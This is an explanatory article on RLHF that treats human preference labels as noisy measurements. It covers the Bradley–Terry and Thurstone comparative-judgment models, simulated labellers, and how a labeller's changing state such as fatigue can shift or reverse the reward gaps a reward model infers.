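# Human preference labels as noisy measurements, and how they differ from a fixed reward function

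## Reward functions, preference labels and the claim that every label carries error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score, called the reward. In most textbook problems, a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward, such as a point for winning a game or for every moment a pole stays upright. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces that rule with people's judgments. The method became famous at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and developers of language models have since relied on it for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone. The judgments are collected as preference labels, each of which records that one person, on one occasion, preferred one of two outputs to the other.

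The people who give these labels get tired and bored, learn things, and change their tastes, so their judgments can shift, while a line of code that awards a point for winning always applies the same rule. How much this difference matters for training depends on what a label measures, and researchers disagree about that.

### Reward functions, with and without chance

Reinforcement learning is usually formalized as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the learner can be in), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, often giving later rewards less weight.

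Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the program turns the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, it learns to heat the room when it is cold. The reward function is fixed throughout, so a room at 69°F always earns a reward of 1.

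In the general theory of reinforcement learning, the reward can be random, and only its distribution is fixed. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook treats it this way. There, p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. That probability depends only on the current state and action, and R(s, a) is the average reward for the pair. Some courses assume a deterministic reward, which is the same number every time. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a chapter of notes for an introductory class, does so as a simplification.

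One of their examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. A search may turn up several cans or none, but the average number per search is fixed, so a learner can average out the randomness by searching many times.

Suppose the thermostat's reward instead comes from a resident who presses a button when she feels comfortable. At 66 degrees she presses it if she has just climbed the stairs, but not if she has spent an hour at her desk. The program records only the temperature. If her trips up the stairs happened at random, in the same proportion every week, the reward would be random but its average would stay constant, and the theory would still apply. But if she catches a cold in the third week, or gets used to a cooler house, the same state and action start to earn a different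 average reward, and the program has no record of the cause.

Sutton and Barto handle problems of this kind by requiring the state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. One could add the resident's health to the state, but somebody would have to measure it. The important distinction is therefore between a reward rule that depends only on state and action, with or without chance, and one that also depends on a changing variable nobody recorded.

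### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF begins with a language model that can already follow instructions, and it then takes three steps.

Developers first collect comparisons from labellers, usually paid workers with detailed written guidance, who read a prompt and two responses and choose the better one. On some interfaces, they also rate how much better it is. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Most of this extra detail is not used in training, because developers usually reduce each judgement to a winner and a loser.

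Next, developers fit a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. They adjust it until the responses people chose tend to score higher than the ones people rejected.

In the last step, the original model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model to produce responses that score higher. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the starting model, because optimising hard against an imperfect score tends to exploit its flaws. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

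When RLHF is described as a Markov decision process, the prompt is the state and the entire response is the action. The episode usually ends after that action, with no next state. The bigger change from the thermostat problem is that a learned model replaces the reward function, which was a static part of the environment. All of that model's information about human preference comes from the labels or from the text the underlying language model was previously trained on.

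The link between labels and rewards is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It holds that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the reward gap, the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the gap is 1 and the probability that A is preferred is about 0.73. In 100 comparisons of this pair, we would expect about 73 labels for A and 27 for B. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because adding a constant to both doesn't change the gap. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5.

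Labellers never report rewards, so training applies the formula in reverse to infer them from choices. The loss for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response the labeller chose. With a gap of 1 in A's favour, a label for A has a loss of about 0.31 and a label for B about 1.31. If 73 labels in 100 went to A, the gap that minimizes the total loss is the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. The arithmetic is messier with many different pairs and one shared model, but the share of comparisons that a response wins still determines its reward relative to its rival's.

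The formula therefore predicts conflicting labels, including those 27 for B, even if both rewards stay fixed. It has no term for who is judging or when. The reward depends on the prompt and the response, just as the thermostat's reward depends on the temperature.

### "Every preference measurement has an error to it"

Lambert, then working on RLHF at Hugging Face, objected to this in a March 2023 essay for his newsletter, Interconnects, titled *The implicit dynamics of optimizing costs vs. rewards vs. preferences*. The essay describes how the objectives engineers give their programs to optimise have gradually become looser. In control engineering, engineers write a cost, such as the distance from a target, as an explicit formula. In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from an environment or a game, and the learner has to find it. In RLHF, developers fit a function to judgments they gathered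 earlier.

Lambert wrote that costs and rewards are "expected to be deterministic functions", so a given state and action always return the same value. Preferences do not meet this expectation because the person giving the label "has dynamic preferences, so every preference measurement has an error to it". The error may be present immediately or emerge downstream. He lists three psychological effects as mechanisms (mere exposure, operant conditioning and hedonic adaptation) and says that even a well-instructed crowd worker's preferences will shift over time.

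"Deterministic" is too strong, as the can-collecting robot shows, but the objection holds without that word. Lambert puts it better in his own analogy, where he compares modelling preferences as a single number to training on an environment that has several reward functions and no labels to show which one is active, as with the resident and her button.

The word "so" raises a second difficulty, because a changing preference can still be measured accurately, just as a thermometer can accurately measure a changing temperature. A label from Tuesday might perfectly record what the labeller preferred on Tuesday. It is wrong only relative to some other target, such as what she prefers on most days or what users will want once the model is released. RLHF does need such a target, since a reward model keeps scoring new responses after labelling ends, and this may be what Lambert meant by errors that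 emerge downstream. But the size of the error then depends on the target one picks. The essay also argues from general psychology and reports no measurements of labellers, so it gives good reason to expect labels to shift but no indication of how far.

The later versions are more careful. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, replaced "deterministic" with the claim that reinforcement learning assumes rewards to be "stable and determinative". They also removed the line about every measurement carrying an error, and instead wrote that human preferences "constantly drift" with experience. For example, a labeller's preferences may shift while she works through many examples in a row, yet the training treats her labels as independent.

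The loss adds up one term per comparison, and no term depends on earlier comparisons. Suppose a labeller has just read forty long, padded answers and has begun to favour anything short. Her next label is partly a result of what she has just read, but the loss counts it the same as if it were her first of the day. The reward model has no input that would let it attribute the change to her rather than to the responses.

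Lambert and colleagues also divided the premises of RLHF into assumptions, which some body of theory makes explicit, and presumptions, which are common working practice. One presumption they identified is that a reward function is still suitable to optimise even though preferences change over time and between contexts. They did not test this presumption, but their open questions included how repetitive labelling shifts a person's preferences.

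The textbook's version of 29 November 2026 keeps the passage on drift and the example of sequential labelling almost word for word, and it still lists the question about repetitive labelling as open. So more than three years after the essay, Lambert, the person most associated with the claim, presents the direction of the effect as a fact and its course as unknown. He words the claim most usefully in his lecture on the same material, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, where he tells students that preferences "drift during and after labeling". Drift during labelling makes the labels in one dataset inconsistent with each other, while drift afterwards can leave even a consistent dataset out of date. The lecture also calls a learned reward model "a moving, noisy proxy", which is a little loose, because the model stays fixed until somebody retrains it, while the preferences it represents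 move.

### Kinds of error

The word "error" is too broad in these passages. In the standard vocabulary of measurement science, published by the JCGM, a joint committee of international measurement organisations, measurement error is the sum of two components. Random error varies unpredictably between repeated measurements, and metrologists generally assume that it would average to zero over infinitely many of them. Systematic error, in the JCGM definition, "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner", so repeating the measurement doesn't remove it, but anyone who knows its size can correct for it. If a bathroom scale reads two kilograms too heavy on average and its readings also vary unpredictably by 100 grams, the two kilograms are systematic error and the variation is random error.

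Random error in preference labels is independent from one label to the next and favours neither response on average. An example is a slip of the mouse that is equally likely to hit either button. Systematic error pushes labels in a consistent direction. If labellers tend to prefer the longer response whatever its quality, collecting more labels from the same people will not remove that bias.

Labeller state, meaning any temporary condition of the labeller that affects the judgment, can resemble random noise or produce a systematic bias. If tiredness makes people favour the shorter answer, the effect might pass for noise when the affected labels are spread thinly across a large dataset. But if one team labelled the whole dataset at the end of long shifts, the same tiredness pushes nearly every affected label the same way. An analyst often cannot tell which has happened. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk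 (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that the datasets available for study often carry timestamps and sometimes identify the labeller, but usually lack any record of time on task, breaks, workload or what the person had seen beforehand.

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. For labels, the natural check is test–retest agreement, which is how often the same person gives the same label to the same pair on two occasions. Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Random error lowers reliability. Systematic error can make a measurement much less valid without making it less reliable, as with a scale that reads two kilograms heavy every morning.

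*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from labelling. Developers ask which response is more helpful, and one labeller consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while another takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". The first labeller may give almost exactly the same labels on a retest. Her labels record a real preference, but possibly about a different quality from the one the developers meant, and retesting would not reveal the mismatch.

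Retests can overstate or understate the error in a person's labels. If a labeller has changed her mind between the two sessions, her labels will disagree even though both were accurate when she gave them. Her labels may also agree because she was equally irritable on both days and her mood biased them in the same way.

All of these terms make sense only if there is something for the label to be right or wrong about. Ghafouri and colleagues list the relevant assumptions behind RLHF: each person has a preference about the responses, the labelling task captures it, and pooling the labels of people who disagree recovers the true signal. Three views of the label fit these assumptions to different degrees. In the first, a label is a reading of a fixed reward with random error, so conflicting labels scatter around one stable answer. In the second, a label reflects a preference that varies with the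 labeller's state, so a reward model fits a mixture of the states its labellers happened to be in. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this as a hypothesis still to be tested. In the third, the labeller had no settled preference to report and either formed one on the spot or gave an answer only because the task required it. Ghafouri and colleagues defend this view for some labels, especially on questions of value.

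## First view: labels are random readings of a fixed reward

Psychologists studied noisy comparisons long before computer scientists used them. Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that the same person, shown the same pair on two occasions, doesn't always give the same answer. People who run labelling projects see the same inconsistency. Thurstone wanted to build measurement scales despite it, both for physical qualities like weight and for qualities that can't be physically measured, such as the excellence of handwriting.

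He proposed that each object sets off a process in the observer by which she recognises how heavy or how good it is. He called this the discriminal process, a deliberately noncommittal term, because the mathematics is the same whether the process is mental or neural. The process fluctuates, so the same handwriting specimen looks a little better on some occasions and a little worse on others. The level of excellence that comes up most often is the specimen's place on the scale, and the standard deviation of the readings around it is the discriminal dispersion. An observer comparing two specimens gets one reading of each and prefers the specimen with the higher reading, so if the two are close in quality, the worse one sometimes wins.

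### The law of comparative judgment

The law recovers the distance between two specimens from the share of comparisons that each one wins:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the scale values, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the two dispersions. r is the correlation between the two readings within a single judgment, and it is positive if specimen 1 tends to look better than usual when specimen 2 does too. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two readings. x₁₂ is the observed proportion of judgments in favour of specimen 1, converted into standard deviations with the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 84% becomes about 1.

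Thurstone worked through five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. Case V, the simplest, sets r to zero and makes all the dispersions equal. Taking that common dispersion as the unit of measurement gives

S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂

where 1.4142 is the square root of 2. A specimen that wins 70% of its comparisons with another is therefore 0.74 units better. Had r been 0.5, the same 70% would have meant a distance of 0.52, and with r at −0.5 it would have meant 0.91. The comparisons can't settle which is right if every pair may have its own r, because there are then always more unknowns than equations. Somebody has to make an assumption about r before the scale exists at all.

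The law originally applied to one observer who judges each pair many times. Case II extends it to a group whose members judge each pair once, which requires the further assumption that their readings of a specimen also follow a normal curve. Thurstone considered this assumption safe for practical purposes if the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the specimens. Preference datasets for language models pool the labels of many people, so they are much closer to the group version, and the same condition applies to them.

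In *Psychophysical Analysis*, a companion paper from the same year, Thurstone reported that in several studies the distance between two points on the scale came out practically the same whichever neighbouring stimulus he used as the base for the calculation. This is the best kind of evidence for the first view's claim that a stable scale underlies the fluctuating judgments, because a scale built from one set of comparisons agreed with another set. He also reported that the normal curve did not fit certain stimuli, although most of his distributions were reasonably close to it.

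### Other routes to the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, which training uses to turn labels into rewards, has the same structure with a logistic curve in place of the normal one. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce arrived at the same formula without assuming anything about fluctuating readings. Under his choice axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee, adding juice should leave the ratio of tea to coffee at two to one. It follows that each option has a positive value v, and the probability of choosing A over B is v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)). Setting v(A) = e^r(A), and likewise for B, turns this into the Bradley–Terry formula.

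Economists use a more general family called random utility models, which include the noise explicitly. Each option has a total utility U(A) = r(A) + ε(A), where r(A) is fixed and ε(A) is a fresh random draw each time, and the person chooses the option with the higher total. She prefers A whenever ε(B) − ε(A) is less than the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). With independent normal errors of equal variance, this is Case V. If the errors instead follow a double exponential distribution, a lopsided bell curve with one long tail, the difference between two of them follows the logistic curve, and the result is Bradley–Terry.

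Yellott's 1977 paper *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* credits Holman and Marley with this equivalence but adds that other error distributions give exactly the same choice probabilities for paired comparisons. Only choices among three options single out the double exponential. Preference labels on pairs therefore can't reveal the exact shape of the noise.

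This matters little in practice, because even the normal and logistic curves are hard to tell apart. Suppose we fit both to a pair that splits 70 to 30. For a pair with twice the reward gap, the normal curve predicts that labelers will choose the better response 85% of the time, and the logistic curve predicts 84%. At four times the gap, they predict 98% and 97%.

Random utility models also don't specify what ε is. It could be an error in reading a stable preference, or the preference itself could change from moment to moment. The labels look the same in both cases, as long as the changes are independent and average to zero. So the first view can accept much of Lambert's objection that people have dynamic preferences, because it allows a person's taste to fluctuate around a fixed point.

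### Why a comparison is steadier than a score

Suppose a developer asks for marks out of ten instead of comparisons. A labeller in a good mood gives a response 7, and on a bad day she gives the same response 5. Thurstone described this with handwriting: an observer who feels more generous than usual sees a little more excellence in specimen A, but at the same moment she sees a little more in specimen B, for the same reason. If the mood m adds the same amount to both, it drops out of the difference:

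(r(A) + m) − (r(B) + m) = r(A) − r(B)

Comparing responses side by side can greatly reduce the noise. Suppose a labeller's mood shifts all her judgments in one sitting by an error with a standard deviation of 3, and each response adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two scores from different days then has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. If she compares the responses side by side, only the independent errors remain, and the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4. The shared mood corresponds to a correlation r of 0.9 in the law of comparative judgment. If r were 1 and the dispersions were equal, the square root in that law, which is the standard deviation of the difference, would be zero and she would never contradict herself.

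The same subtraction removes constant differences in strictness, so a harsh labeller and a lenient one can disagree about every score and still make identical comparisons.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They asked for comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also ran a controlled test of the two formats, with a program in place of the human labeller. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robotics tasks, where the size of the rewards varied a lot, but neither format was consistently better on Atari. The test is evidence that comparisons are easier to learn from, but with no human labeller it could not measure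 the effect of human moods.

Some shifts don't cancel. Thurstone noted that an unusually good specimen can make the one beside it look worse, which makes r negative. He thought this contrast effect would be slight for complicated material like handwriting. A mood that affects only one of the responses doesn't cancel either, as when an impatient labeller marks down only the long answer.

### Disagreement shows the size of the reward gap

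If labellers always chose the response with the higher reward, a brilliant answer would beat a useless one by 100 labels to 0, and a slightly better answer would beat a slightly worse one by the same margin. The labels would show the order of the responses but not how far apart their rewards are.

When labels are noisy, they split more evenly the closer the two rewards are. As with the 73–27 split earlier, the estimated reward gap is the logarithm of the ratio of labels for A to labels for B. Its standard error is approximately 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of labels and p is the fraction that prefer A.

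| Labels for A, out of 100 | Estimated reward gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 70 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 90 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| 99 | 4.60 | about 1 |
| 100 | infinite | undefined |

If 70 of 100 labels favor one option, the estimated reward difference is ln(70/30) = 0.85, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.3. The estimate becomes less precise as agreement rises, because it depends on fewer dissenting labels. Thurstone warned that observed proportions of 0.99 and 0.55 are not equally reliable, and he weighted the equations differently to account for this.

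When all 100 labels favour A, the formula divides by zero and the estimated gap is infinite. We know the order, and if the model holds, the gap is probably above 3.5, since a smaller one would usually have produced at least one label for B. But the labels put no upper limit on the gap. In a real reward model, other things keep the estimate finite, such as limits on the network's weights or comparisons with intermediate responses.

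Reinforcement learning needs these distances. One way of answering might always be decent, while another is excellent half the time and poor the other half. We can't tell which has the higher average reward just from knowing that excellent beats decent and decent beats poor, because that depends on how far apart the three are.

The estimates can also be checked against a third pair. If A beats B with 70% of the labels and B beats C with 70%, the two reward gaps add up to 1.69, so A should beat C with about 84%. If A and C instead split the labels evenly, no single reward per response can explain the results, however much noise one allows.

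However, the distances are in units of noise, so this kind of reward measures how much better one response is relative to how erratically people judge the difference. If more careful labellers judged the same pair, A might get 90 labels instead of 70. The estimated gap would then rise from 0.85 to 2.20, although neither response had changed.

### Slips that don't depend on the gap

The Bradley–Terry model predicts too few errors on very easy comparisons. If the reward gap is 10, it predicts that the worse response will win about once in 22,000 comparisons, but people press the wrong button far more often than that.

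Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers completely at random. The predicted probability becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05

so it never rises above 95% or falls below 5%. They reasoned that human labellers have some constant probability of error, which doesn't shrink to zero however extreme the gap gets. The adjustment also protects the reward model from accidents. With a gap of 10, one contrary label has a loss of about 10 under the plain formula, and training will distort the rewards to reduce it. With the adjustment the loss is 3.

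They did not explain where the 10% came from, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out. That paper tests a version that fits the rate of random answers to the labels. This seems more sensible, since there is no reason to expect the same rate for two-second robot clips and for essays. A 10% rate of random answers means that labellers get about 5% of the obvious cases wrong, because half of all random answers are correct by luck.

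### Simulated labellers

Researchers who compare training methods need thousands of labels for every run, and collecting them from people is too slow and expensive. Many robot tasks already have a programmed reward, so a program can replace the human labeller by checking which clip earned more. A labeller that always picks the clip with the higher reward is called an oracle.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) considered the oracle unrealistic and built a benchmark, *B-Pref*, with five flawed alternatives to it. They tested these on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks.

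| Simulated labeller | Behaviour | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close pairs | Rewards enter the formula unscaled |
| Myopic | Gives less weight to what happened earlier in the clip | Each step further back counts 10% less |
| Mistaken | Identifies the better clip, then sometimes gives the opposite answer | 10% of answers |
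| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward | A minimum reward |
| Indifferent | Declares a tie if the two rewards are close | A maximum difference |

Only the stochastic and mistaken labellers make random errors. The myopic labeller gives an event twenty steps before the end of a clip only 12% of the weight of the final moment. It would give the same answer to the same pair every time, so a retest would never expose this systematic error.

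Lee and colleagues found that the standard training methods often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken labellers. But on the harder task of making a four-legged robot walk, training went better with the indifferent or skipping labeller than with the oracle. This fits the argument about reward gaps, because a tie shows that two clips have similar rewards, which the oracle's labels cannot show.

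The paper changes one flaw at a time to isolate its effect, and acknowledges that no single simulated labeller may model real people exactly. None of the five gets tired, though, and the programmed reward behind their answers stays the same throughout a run. A training method can therefore pass all of these tests without being tested on a labeller whose preferences change.

Later researchers have mostly adjusted the amount of noise. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 labellers, giving each labeller its own random mixture of settings chosen to produce error rates mainly between 15% and 40%. An earlier study had found human error rates of 12% to 37%, so the simulated crowds make about as many errors as people do, though not necessarily on the same pairs.

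The benchmark's labellers are still in use. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to suit 30 simulated users with different tastes. To make the users more realistic, they picked one of the five kinds of noise at random for each label. They used two noise intensities, which altered 16% and 28% of the original labels. They left real human preferences to future work.

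In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) used the stochastic labeller and mistaken labellers with error rates of 10% and 15%. They also ran a small trial in which five volunteers gave 400 labels to teach a simulated arm to open a window. However, the interface showed each clip's cumulative reward above it. The volunteers didn't have to follow this score, but seeing it makes their labels a poor guide to how people err without one.

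Simulations with a changing user can still hold the reward fixed. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) simulated people learning to walk in an exoskeleton, a powered frame that assists the legs. Over the first 200 comparisons, the simulated body adapts to the device, so the same settings gradually produce different physical results. The user's preferences among those results stay constant, apart from random noise. The study does show that preferences are much harder to predict when two options have similar rewards. The best method needed about 413 comparisons to predict 90% of preferences correctly on a test set that included very close pairs, but only about 50 when the test left those out. Park and Collins haven't yet tried the method on people, and they say the target accuracy in physical studies should depend on how reliable human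 preferences turn out to be.

### How human labels compare with simulated ones

In early experiments on eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were between half as efficient as an oracle's and equally efficient, though they ran each task only once with human labels. On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as 5,500 oracle labels or slightly worse, and often matched 3,300 oracle labels. The researchers suggested that labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors and the contractors' uneven pace might explain the gap.

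In two cases programs learned better from people's labels than from the oracle's. Labellers of a four-legged robot had instructions to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and labellers of a driving game tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car. Both groups were applying a slightly different standard from the programmed reward, and it happened to be easier to learn from. Their departures from that reward were therefore not random errors.

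Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared human labels with an oracle's much more thoroughly. They trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run over ten rounds of feedback. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. In the first round, when everyone judged the same clips of nearly random movement, the crowd's label matched the oracle's for 71% of pairs on standing, 75% on walking and 58% on running.

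This is low for a vote of fifty. If each person had an independent 60% chance of choosing the clip with the higher programmed reward, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from ties, which the crowd could declare but the oracle never did. Agreement between participants was poor, so many of the clips may have been too similar for anyone to do much better than guess. People may also have had a different idea of good standing or running from the one in the code, and adding more voters would not remove that difference.

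Nevertheless, the crowd's labels produced better results than the oracle's after one round. The figure trained on the crowd's labels reached 87% of the walking score of a figure trained directly on the programmed reward, while the figure trained on the oracle's labels reached 69%. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the advantage to the crowd's ties, which conveyed weaker preferences.

By the last round the participants agreed with each other much more, yet their labels had become less useful. In the training that followed, the figure that the crowd taught to stand averaged 61% of the benchmark score, while the one the oracle taught averaged 96%. The oracle-taught figures also scored higher at walking and running, but by smaller margins. If people had disagreed only because of random error around the programmed reward, better agreement should have brought the crowd's results closer to the oracle's.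 The authors think people have trouble guiding the figure once its movements are nearly right. The crowd let through, for example, a figure that was supposed to walk but had learned to run, with both feet leaving the ground.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that simulated labels are a reasonable way to develop training methods, but that findings about final performance may not apply to people. Their comparison used only the oracle, so it doesn't show whether the stochastic or mistaken labeller would have matched people more closely.

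### What the view has to assume

For a reward model to recover a fixed reward from noisy labels, the chance of an error should depend only on the reward gap, perhaps with a constant rate of slips added. Thurstone didn't believe this held in general. He expected some specimens, such as beautiful but unusual handwriting or a page in German script, to be harder to judge than others, and his full equation gives each specimen its own dispersion. Case V and Bradley–Terry drop these separate dispersions. If one of two long technical answers contains a serious mistake that most labellers can't spot, the labels might split 55 to 45, and the model would infer a reward gap of 0.2. It can't distinguish a pair that is hard to judge from a pair of nearly equal quality.

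The errors also have to be independent. Suppose the 100 labels for a pair come from ten teams of ten people, and each team's supervisor explains the guidelines in her own way. If teammates' answers correlate at 0.2 as a result, the standard error on a 70–30 split is about 0.37 instead of 0.22, and the 100 labels carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. If all the teams had the same supervisor, her influence would shift the estimate, and the standard error would not reflect that shift.

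Most importantly, this view requires the quantity being measured to stay fixed. Thurstone took the "true" distance between two stimuli to be the average over several hundred judgments. He mentioned practice, fatigue and sensory adaptation among the unusual conditions that might produce readings outside the normal range, but practice and fatigue are normal for a paid labeller in her third hour of work.

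An average can also be computed when the underlying preference isn't stable. Suppose a labeller prefers A in 45 of her 50 morning comparisons, changes her mind over lunch, and prefers A in 25 of her 50 afternoon comparisons. The total is 70 out of 100, and the estimated reward gap is 0.85, as before. But her morning labels imply a gap of 2.2 and her afternoon labels a gap of zero, so the estimate describes a preference she didn't have at either time.

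## Second view: labels depend on the labeller's changing state

On the second view, the reward a labeller assigns to a response depends partly on her state, which the reward function does not take as an input. Suppose the labeller who changed her mind over lunch had also noted how tired she was each time she gave a label. An analyst could then fit one reward gap to her morning labels and another to her afternoon labels, and they would no longer look contradictory. Ordinary preference data don't include such notes.

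Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk put this view into equations. They separate the conditions of the work, such as its volume and content, from the rater's state, which covers her mood, her attention and how well she is managing her emotions. A *rater state shift* is a systematic change in that state that develops during labelling and lasts for some time. A *rater state confound* is a label that reflects the state instead of a stable judgment about the responses. A shift does not always produce a confound, since even an exhausted rater will usually prefer a correct sum to a wrong one.

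Most research on differences between labellers concerns fairly stable characteristics, such as beliefs or cultural background. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider how the same person's judgements change over time. They suspect that labellers under long strain come to prefer replies that comfort the user immediately over replies that move on to advice. The strain might come from other work, if a vendor moves people between safety labelling and preference labelling, or from the preference task itself, when the prompts concern abuse or self-harm. They predict that this preference grows with the total time a labeller has spent on distressing material.

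Only the companies hold the records needed to test that prediction. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such a change in preference labellers. They use equations to work out what follows if labels depend on the labeller's state, whatever that state is.

### Adding the state to the formula

Write r(x, y | s) for the reward that a labeller in state s assigns to response y, given prompt x. Within a single state, the Bradley–Terry model applies as before:

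P(A preferred to B | s) = σ(r(x, A | s) − r(x, B | s))

Here σ is the logistic function. The dataset doesn't record s, so a reward model learns from labels that come from all the states together. To find the overall share of labels for A, we multiply the probability in each state by the fraction of labels that come from that state, w(s), and add up the results:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ w(s) × P(A preferred to B | s)

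If almost every label comes from the same state, one term dominates the sum, which then reduces to the ordinary formula. The first view is therefore a special case of the second. The weights can also differ between pairs. For example, if labellers always see the longest conversations at the end of a shift, tired labellers will supply a larger share of the labels for those conversations than for the rest.

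### A rested labeller and a tired one

Suppose response A is more accurate than response B, and the extra accuracy is worth 2 units of reward, but A is also 300 words longer. A rested labeller doesn't mind the length, so her reward gap between A and B is +2 and she prefers A 88% of the time. When she is tired, every extra hundred words lowers a response's reward by 1 unit. Her gap is then 2 − 3 = −1, and she prefers A only 27% of the time.

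If half the labels come from each state, A wins 57.5% of them. Fitting a reward model to this pair would give a gap of 0.30, the natural logarithm of 57.5/42.5. This matches neither state's gap nor the average of the two, which is 0.5 and would correspond to A winning about 62% of the labels.

| Labels from the tired state | Labels for A | Inferred reward gap | Average of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
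| 0% | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 57.5% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 65% | 48.3% | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 45.2% | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| 100% | 26.9% | −1.00 | −1.00 |

When a change in the work schedule means that 70% of the labels come from the tired state, the pooled preference reverses and the reward model scores B above A. This happens even though the responses and the labeller's preferences in each state are the same as before.

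In the 65% row, B wins most of the pooled labels, although the average gap still slightly favours A. This happens because the logistic curve flattens, so a very strong preference produces only a few more labels than a fairly strong one. The two measures can disagree much more than this. If a quarter of the labels come from a state with a gap of +5 and the rest from a state with a gap of −1, the average gap is +0.5, but A wins only 45% of the labels.

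*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies the same problem across different users and tasks. The algebra is the same whether the two gaps belong to two people or to one person on two days. Earlier work had shown that a single comparison per user can't recover the average reward, however many users take part. Aiyer and Shao prove that each user has to judge the same pair repeatedly, and that the number of repeats needed grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average reward to be detected. Detecting a difference ten times smaller requires some extra repeats, but not ten times as many.

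Real datasets rarely contain repeated judgments of the same pair by the same labeller. Aiyer and Shao point to one release from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models, in which 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, or fewer than three each on average. Repeats within a single state would be even harder to collect, because the labeller would have to judge the same pair several times before her state changed. The proof also assumes that each answer is independent of the others, but someone who saw the pair ten minutes ago probably remembers what she chose.

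### Which effects drop out of a comparison

The labeller's state affects the label only if it affects the gap between the two responses' rewards. A good mood that raises both rewards equally leaves the gap unchanged, as it does on the first view. This holds even if the size of the increase depends on the prompt, because both responses answer the same prompt.

| What the state changes | Reward in state s | Reward gap in state s |
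|---|---|---|
| Her general generosity | r(y) + m(s) | Unchanged |
| How sharply she tells responses apart | c(s) × r(y) | Same sign, larger or smaller |
| How much she cares about a feature f, such as length | r(y) + k(s) × f(y) | Moves by k(s) × (f(A) − f(B)) |

A distracted labeller, with a low c(s), still prefers the better response more often than not. Her labels are closer to 50–50, so they shrink the inferred gap between the responses without reversing it. The rested and tired example belongs in the last row, with length as the feature. If A and B had been equally long, the labeller's tiredness would have had no effect, so tiredness can make the same labeller misleading on some pairs but not others.

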